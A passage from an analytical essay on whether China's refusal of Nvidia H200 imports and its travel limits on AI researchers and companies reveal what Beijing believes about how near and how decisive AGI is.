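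Washington was not the main obstacle to chip sales to China. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released US licence records in November (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The US approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China over six months, including AMD's as well as Nvidia's (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

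| Stage | AI chips | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese orders for 2026, reported in December 2025 | Over 2 million H200s | Unnamed people |
| Nvidia's stock at that time | 700,000 | Unnamed people |
| Sales Washington approved in six months | Nearly 900,000, including AMD's | US licence records |
| Purchases Beijing was considering in July 2026 | Perhaps under 200,000 H200s | Unnamed people |
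| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s | Two unnamed people |
| Delivered to the mainland | Probably 30,000 to 90,000 H200s | Estimate from leaks and Nvidia's accounts |

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with the others. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost $16.2 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported selling to China in the quarter. If Kessler was right in July, they can't have arrived earlier either. Nvidia may still have owned most of them, other sellers may have sent them, or the two sources may have been wrong. The case that Beijing refused chips doesn't depend on this stockpile, but some estimates of the cost do.

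On November 17 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, so the halt isn't evidence of a new decision in Beijing. But it makes Chan's test harder to apply from now on, because the test depends on whether China refuses chips it is offered.

By mid-November 2026, Beijing had published no general ban on the H200. It had approved small purchases for particular companies but withheld permission for large purchases. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) explains that buyers need China's permission to import the chips as well as an American licence.

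Chinese companies have turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia chip built for workstations. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), another Reuters story. If officials let these chips in, they would clearly be softening their position, since a year earlier they told companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. But Nvidia warned partners that they might get only 5 to 10% of their orders, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* gives an even lower estimate. Small deliveries in 2027 would therefore not show that Beijing had blocked the rest.

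### What refusing cost

China gave up much more by refusing the H200 than by refusing the H20. The table gives Nvidia's specifications for its chips and the usual outside estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese alternative when Beijing made these decisions. Training depends mostly on how fast a chip calculates. Running a finished model for users, called inference, often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory.

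| Chip | Calculations per second, at 16-bit precision | Memory speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 trillion | 4.0 terabytes a second |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 750 trillion | 3.2 terabytes a second |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 trillion | 4.8 terabytes a second |

Beijing's refusal of the H200 is better evidence of what it believes about AGI than its refusal of the H20. Huawei's 910C is on paper five times as fast as the H20 for training, so a government could turn the H20 down without losing much, whatever it believed about AGI. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 and about a third faster than the 910C. Its advantage over Huawei's chips is larger in practice because developers know Nvidia's software and have built their training methods around it. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, after official encouragement to use Huawei's chips, had failed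 to train a new model on them and gone back to Nvidia's.

A rough measure of the computing power that China gave up is

computing power forgone = chips kept out × calculations per second per chip.

The estimates below assume that all the chips would otherwise have been running in China by mid-2026, and that buyers found no replacement for them. They leave out the chips that did arrive, because including them would change the results little. The fourth column uses the official capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS and assumes that officials also measured it at 16-bit precision.

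| Chips kept out | Number | Calculations per second | Share of China's official AI capacity | Same power in Ascend 910Cs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 27% | 790,000 |
| Nvidia's stock in December 2025 | 700,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 32% | 920,000 |
| All reported orders | 2 million | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 91% | 2.6 million |

The bottom row is unrealistically high, because Nvidia would have had to make another 1.3 million chips and Washington would have had to license them all. The 700,000 chips already in stock are a better guide, which suggests that Beijing gave up about a quarter to a third of the country's official AI capacity. The loss for frontier laboratories may have been proportionally larger, because the official total includes many weak chips.

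This much computing power would have made a difference at the frontier. To match the largest American training run in Luong's comparison, a cluster of 100,000 H200s working at 40% of their rated speed would need

5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days.

The same cluster could repeat the training of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in under five days.

Companies could have bought Huawei's chips with the money they saved, but Huawei made too few for this to reduce the loss much. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, so even the chips said to be in Hong Kong are worth more than a year of that output. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Huawei also has trouble getting enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import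 licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese-made chips as having cornered the home market, which they did partly because officials kept competitors out.

Prices on the unofficial market are another sign that Chinese chips had not filled the gap, since few buyers would consider such high prices if they could easily use a 910C instead. By late October, sellers in the mainland wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is roughly $112,000 per chip, compared with $27,000 through official channels, though the higher figure includes the rest of the server. The same month, a Chinese university's tender listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, according to EconoTimes.

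### Smuggled chips and computers rented abroad

Chinese laboratories did have other ways to get American computing power, including smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Given that range, smuggling could have replaced anywhere from almost none to a large share of the refused H200s. The high unofficial prices suggest that smuggling fell well short of demand.

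Rented computing was probably more important. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore without importing them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200 and not allowed in China by Washington. An export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad.

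Washington introduced a rule in November to close this route. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies. The investment bank Jefferies thinks the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year, Technopolis News reports. Not all of that is Chinese demand. For comparison, the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies wanted would have cost $54 billion, so overseas data centres may have given them access to computing power on a similar scale.

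Beijing seems to have known about this and accepted it. When officials told ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, they were objecting more to the chips' location than to Chinese companies using them. The policy seems to be to use Chinese chips in data centres at home and American chips for training abroad. It hasn't worked well in Hong Kong, which cannot power the chips it is supposed to hold, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 600,000 H200s would need 900 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

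Beijing's refusal of the H200 is weaker evidence about its view of AGI because Chinese laboratories were already training on better chips in rented computers overseas. A government that thought AGI was near could have refused the H200 for that reason, but it would have been taking a big risk, since Washington could cut off that supply at any time and tried to in November.

### Huawei, security and bargaining

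The desire to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers explains more of what Beijing did than any other motive. It explains the rule on state-funded data centres and the preference for keeping H200s out of the mainland. It also fits AsiaOne's account of the July channel, under which companies could use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but were supposed to give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, likewise thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News.

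If Huawei could already sell every chip it made, letting in Nvidia's would not have reduced its sales in 2026. Protecting Huawei makes more sense over a longer period, because the benefits take years to arrive. Engineers who have to use Huawei's chips will write software for them and report their faults, and investors will build factories if they trust that buyers won't return to Nvidia.

At least some officials sincerely fear that Nvidia's chips allow hidden access. American legislators had proposed making chip companies build location tracking into exported chips, and the CAC cited such technology when it summoned Nvidia. The company denied that its chips had backdoors. The H200's export terms can't have reassured Beijing, because the chips travelled from Taiwan through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25%, and the licence conditions included third-party testing. Security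 concerns also explain why the early advice was strongest for government work, but not why officials let ByteDance have 10,000 H200s, since a company with hundreds of millions of Chinese users would be an excellent target for spies.

A simpler security concern is that Washington might stop the supply. Nvidia's halt in November, the same week as the new rule on rented computing, shows that this concern was reasonable. A Chinese company that had built its plans around the H200 would have been looking for another supplier within a year.

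The timing fits quite well with the explanation that Beijing was bargaining with Washington. After Chinese officials turned away the H20, Trump offered the H200. They blocked the H200 in January, while the two governments were preparing for a summit, and eased the restrictions slightly afterward. However, if Beijing had only been holding out for better terms, it would probably have let the chips in once the summit was over, and the large shipments were still waiting in November. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials in the trade talks wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-speed memory, which Huawei needs to make its own chips.

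Low urgency about AGI makes it easier to refuse chips, though it is not itself a reason to refuse them. Officials who wanted to help Huawei or feared American spying had to ask China's best laboratories to wait, and leaders who thought a year's delay might decide the course of the century would have been unlikely to agree. The leadership probably knew about the policy, since it lasted more than a year and involved several agencies, including the CAC, customs and the NDRC.

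### Why a long contest favours refusal

The right choice depends on when leaders expect AI to become decisive. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chips China makes in the first year provide one unit of computing power in total. If companies have to buy Chinese chips, output grows by 50% a year. If they may also buy American ones, Chinese output grows by only 30% a year, but imports add one unit in each of the first two years, after which Washington stops them.

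| Years passed | Total computing power if China refuses imports | Total if China accepts them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 113 | 45 |

The imports would nearly double the computing power available for AI, so leaders who expected the contest to end in two years should accept them. Refusing makes sense for leaders who expected it to last ten years, even if they were certain that AI would decide the balance of power, and for leaders who cared only about a strong chip industry for ordinary economic reasons.

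The example assumes that protection makes the Chinese chip industry grow faster, which may be false. If machines and memory limit Huawei's output, rather than demand, the industry would grow at the same rate either way, and refusing imports would only leave China with less computing power. Beijing may therefore have been mistaken, but the inference about its beliefs would still hold because it depends on what its leaders thought they would gain.

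Rough percentages can show how much the refusal should change an observer's mind. Suppose leaders who thought AI decisive and near would keep out most of the H200s on offer 10% of the time, those who thought it decisive but distant 60%, and those who saw it as a general-purpose technology 50%. The refusal then favours "decisive but distant" over "decisive and near" by 6 to 1, but over "general-purpose" by only 1.2 to 1. If rented and smuggled chips made refusing much less harmful, the 10% might be 25%, and the first ratio would fall to 2.4 to 1. An observer who initially thought the three beliefs equally likely would then give "decisive and near" a 19% chance, compared with 8% under the original assumption.

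Beijing made an exception for H200s, letting them in for training when its laboratories were struggling, which suggests that officials care about keeping up at the frontier. But it allowed only small numbers. The Straits Times notes that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips, twice the maximum Beijing was reportedly considering for the whole country.

The American rule on rented computing has created a better test than Chan's original one of whether Beijing thinks AGI is close. Until November, officials could turn away chips at home knowing that their companies had others abroad. If companies lose that supply and there are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing could relieve much of the shortage by letting them across the border, and leaders who thought AGI was close would have little reason not to.

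## Travel limits on researchers and barriers to companies leaving China

Beijing has let companies publish their models, but it has made it harder for the companies and the people who build the models to leave China. The travel limits began as advice in early 2025 and had reached the families of some executives by September 2026. They are weaker evidence than they seem that Beijing thinks AI is decisive. A government with that belief would not want to lose the people who build AI, but China also restricts travel by many people whose work nobody considers decisive.

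| Date | Measure | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Advice to AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Unnamed people |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company holds the passports of key staff | Press report |
| March 2026 | Exit bans on founders of the start-up Manus | Press reports |
| April 2026 | Order to Meta to undo its purchase of Manus | Government order |
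| May 2026 | Selected people at private AI firms need approval to go abroad | Unnamed people |
| July 1, 2026 | Outbound investment rules take effect | Published regulation |
| September 15, 2026 | Exit and entry rules take effect | Published regulation |
| September 28, 2026 | Some spouses and children need approval too | Unnamed people |

### From advice to permission

In late February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Taipei Times's (2025) summary of the story, the authorities feared that travellers would give away confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that Washington might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. The Journal drew a parallel with Meng Wanzhou of Huawei, whom Canada arrested in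 2018 at Washington's request. GZERO Media (2025) describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, not an official ban. People who went anyway had to give a detailed report of their contacts when they returned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees so that they could not leave China without approval. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time. Most of those affected worked in research and development, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from DeepSeek's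 managers or from the government.

AI Tool Briefing's blog post *China Locks Down AI Talent* says, crediting Bloomberg, that some DeepSeek executives had their passports held in December 2025. That date is doubtful because The Information had reported on the passports nine months earlier, and Bloomberg's story of May 26, 2026, as reprinted in The Edge Singapore's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, doesn't mention December.

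The May story describes a stricter system. Some engineers at private companies had already been reporting travel plans to the authorities, but they hadn't always needed to wait for an answer. Now selected founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any trip abroad. Officials were choosing them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also says that companies across the industry were collecting passports. The reprinted Bloomberg text doesn't support this, and The Next Web gives the wrong year for the passport collection at DeepSeek, so the approval requirement is better established than the industry-wide passport collection.

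In September, Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The executives' work was considered "paramount to state security", and officials planned to add more people over time, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg each reported part of this, so some limits probably exist. Bloomberg's two stories may share sources, which makes them less independent of each other.

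### How many people, under what rule, for how long

No source establishes how many people need approval. The Next Web mentions "several thousand researchers" as the group the controls might grow to cover, but gives no basis for the number. No source says how long a person stays on the list or how often officials refuse requests. The refusal rate matters most, because if officials approve 19 out of 20 requests within a week, the system is mainly a way to keep track of people, whereas if they approve one in 20, it is close to a travel ban.

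Nobody has identified the rule behind the approvals either. The exit and entry regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect almost four months after Bloomberg's first story and works differently. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), leaves exit bans for breaking technology export rules to the commerce ministry and other central departments. Song and Guan, lawyers at Han Kun, stress that a ban requires a violation, that officials cannot bar someone solely because of their job or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. The people in Bloomberg's stories, by contrast, needed permission because of what they knew.

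The approvals may rest on an older law, on unpublished instructions, or on pressure from employers. Song and Guan distinguish a company's custody of passports from a formal exit ban, which a government body must impose and border officers enforce. Either one stops an engineer from leaving the country, but only the formal ban would leave a record with the immigration authorities.

Order 841 could still affect AI researchers greatly. Song and Guan warn companies that conversation, remote access and cloud storage might each count as moving controlled technology abroad, and tell them to look closely at staff who join foreign competitors. A researcher who explained an unpublished training method to a foreign colleague might therefore break the export rules and then be unable to leave China again. The risk would be greater if the ministries adopt the draft export catalogue of October 2026. The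 regulation limits exit bans for some other offences to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Officials normally have to give the person written reasons, but they need not disclose the ban at all if doing so could affect national security, so some people might learn of it only at the airport.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how China used this "wide remit". Another Singapore scholar, Dylan Loh, said the rules "send a message" about leaks, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). If so, the message was mainly for a Chinese audience, because Xinhua's English summary of the regulation omits the technology clause.

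Low Chinese attendance at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, would not by itself show that the travel limits are keeping researchers at home, because many have another reason to stay away this year. The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris, according to NeurIPS (2026). In March the organisers published a handbook with a link to a US sanctions database, which implied that dozens of Chinese organisations could not take part. Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend and redirected the money to other conferences, according to its *Statement* (2026).

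A low Chinese turnout would therefore be weak evidence about the travel limits. Comparing people within one company would be more useful. A boycott should keep both junior and senior researchers away, whereas an approval list should mostly affect the well-known ones. Even then, some prominent people don't travel much. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, before any of these limits became public, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*.

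### Manus and the rules for companies

A company that moves abroad or sells itself can take a whole team's skills out of China, rather than just one researcher's. Manus, a maker of AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. The Edge Singapore says the deal provoked a backlash in China over the loss of technology and talent. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during an investigation. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-control centre, dates the travel ban on the chief executive to March. In April the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

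The founders' exit bans were probably as important as the order. Meta could return the shares, but its engineers would still know what Manus's staff had taught them. Keeping the founders in China at least stopped them from doing more of the work abroad.

The Manus case is weak evidence that Beijing thinks frontier AI is decisive, because Manus was not a frontier laboratory. Its agent ran largely on models that other companies had trained, including Anthropic's Claude. Officials more likely wanted to discourage other start-ups from moving to Singapore and selling themselves to Americans. Beijing had also intervened in a foreign sale before, in an industry that few people consider decisive. In 2020, while Washington was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale.

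Besides Manus, officials investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad, to see whether they had broken export control laws, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. In late April the NDRC and other agencies told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money in new funding rounds unless they had clearance, The Next Web reports. Many Chinese start-ups are registered overseas, which makes it easier to raise foreign money. After the Manus order, several of them, including Moonshot, considered moving their registration back to the mainland. They had also seen signs that Beijing would make it harder for companies registered overseas to sell shares in China.

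The outbound investment rules, State Council Order No. 837, are the main published measure on companies. The State Council approved them on April 17, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*, and they took effect on July 1. Before that, companies mainly followed separate measures from individual ministries, according to Xie, Huang and colleagues. The new rules have more legal force and create a security review for investments abroad. They also cover individuals who live in China, according to Lan, Wang and Xie (2026), so a founder who sets up a company in Singapore may be personally subject to them.

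One clause restricts sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Without it, a company that could not export a technology could instead send abroad engineers who knew how to build it. But the clause applies only in connection with prohibited exports, so its effect on AI companies depends on which AI technologies China bans from export.

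China's outbound investment regulation applies to every industry. China Daily's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) illustrates it with a port project in Benin, and the government says it wants to promote investment abroad as well as protect national security. Drafting 34 articles takes time, so the regulation probably wasn't just a response to Manus. It gives officials a way to stop another company like Manus from leaving, but any government that was losing valuable companies might want that power.

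### China limited travel long before the AI boom

For years, Beijing has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, according to The Edge Singapore. State companies also commonly hold their senior executives' passports. Many people would call nuclear weapons a decisive technology, but most state-company executives have nothing to do with such technology.

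The limits on AI staff are weaker evidence of what Beijing believes about AI if it often imposes such limits in other fields. Suppose leaders who thought AI was decisive would restrict its top people 90% of the time. If they restricted top people in only 10% of the industries they valued for ordinary reasons, the limits would favour the "decisive" view over the "general-purpose" view by 9 to 1. At 60%, the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1. Nobody has published a count, but China's record suggests the true figure is closer to 60% than to 10%.

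The main objection is that these people work for private firms. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, sees the focus on AI and the deeper reach into the private sector as new. Someone who thinks Beijing rarely does this to private companies might lower the 60% to 30%, which would raise the ratio to 3 to 1. I would not lower it that far. China's nuclear scientists work for the state, but most of its best AI researchers work for technology giants and start-ups, so a government that wanted to treat them like other important scientists would have to extend the limits to private firms.

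The restrictions also affect fields other than AI. The family restrictions cover chip executives, although chips are so important for AI that this is weak evidence of a wider scope. Order 841 is broader. Asia Times describes it as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how in any industry subject to export controls, which would include some makers of solar panels and car batteries.

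Travel limits on AI researchers would be weaker evidence of Beijing's beliefs about AI if it also restricted private staff in several fields with no close connection to AI. They would be stronger evidence if Beijing kept travel restriction lists only for AI and chips, and enforced them even when they hurt business, for instance by stopping Alibaba's executives from meeting foreign cloud customers.

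### Poaching, leaks and arrest

American companies have been offering AI researchers enormous salaries. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that offers in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars made it "hardly surprising" that China wanted to stop people from leaving. He added that China had done well at attracting researchers back, but that their returns might now be "one way journeys". The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, but losing five people to poaching could still badly hurt a laboratory as small as DeepSeek.

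Leaks are a separate concern, because even a loyal employee who returns to China can reveal something while abroad. American laboratories could learn from Chinese methods for training good models with few chips. Chinese staff may also know where their companies get those chips, including any smuggled ones, and American officials would probably want that information.

That knowledge also makes the fear of arrest more reasonable. Meng was arrested over an American case about sanctions on Iran, and someone who helped buy smuggled Nvidia chips might worry about a similar case. But fear of arrest explains the 2025 advice better than the 2026 approvals, because it gives officials little reason to require permission for a holiday in a country that doesn't extradite people to the United States.

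The extension of travel limits to families suggests that Beijing is mainly worried about people leaving for good. Young children have no training methods to leak, but an executive whose family is already in California has less reason to come back from a business trip. Officials may also worry that a foreign government could put pressure on relatives abroad. Bloomberg's sources described the purpose more generally as keeping critical know-how from flowing to the United States.

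Beijing could have any of these motives without believing that AI will decide the balance of power. A government that saw AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity would also mind losing its best engineers to a richer competitor. The motives do imply that Beijing thinks a small number of people matter a great deal. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University compares AI expertise with that of the European scientists whose move to the United States around the Second World War helped make it a superpower. If Chinese leaders have that example in mind, they may well see AI as decisive, but the same migration also strengthened American industry and universities in more ordinary ways.

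### Why guard the people and publish the models

Publishing a model while keeping its builders at home makes sense if the ability to make a model is worth more than the model itself. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3's weights still lacks Moonshot's record of failed experiments and its engineers' sense of what to try when a training run goes wrong. Some of this knowledge would be hard to write down even if Moonshot wanted to, so it spreads mostly when the people who have it move.

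Moonshot would still have K3 if a million people downloaded it, but if ten of its best engineers left for an American company, it would lose them to a competitor.

The difference between sharing a model and losing the team that built it grows over time, because a published model soon goes out of date. If a team produces a new flagship model every six months, a foreign company that downloads the current one gets a single model, which is obsolete within a year. A foreign company that hires the team gets the next six models over three years, and its Chinese competitor has to manage without them. So a government can let its companies give away each model to gain users and influence, and still refuse to let the team leave.

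This argument works less well for methods that Chinese laboratories have already published. These laboratories often describe their models in detailed technical papers, and a researcher who repeats them at a conference leaks nothing. If Beijing only wanted to protect secrets, it could let researchers travel and tell them to discuss published work. Its decision to control their trips makes more sense if it fears losing them or doesn't trust them to be careful.

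Keeping AI researchers and companies in China while allowing model weights to be shared fits a belief that AI is a general-purpose technology, because a country needs engineers to build an industry and gains customers from open models. It fits at least as well with a belief that AI will be decisive but only in the distant future, since engineers who gain experience on the models of 2026 might still matter in 2040, when those models won't. It fits less well with a belief that AI will soon be decisive, because leaders who believed that would be more reluctant to let models be published.

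The travel limits also make it harder for China to keep and attract talent, mostly in later years. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, as Nusca reports. Bloomberg warns that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for the list. Chinese researchers already overseas have a reason to stay there. China still wants researchers like Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, but anyone considering the same move now has to consider whether they would need permission to visit their old colleagues. Leaders planning for 2040 should care about these losses, while leaders who expected the contest to end in two years could ignore them. On this point, the limits therefore fit a belief in near AGI slightly better than a belief in distant AGI. But officials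 may simply have been slow to see the harm, or may think that a short list will not scare many people.
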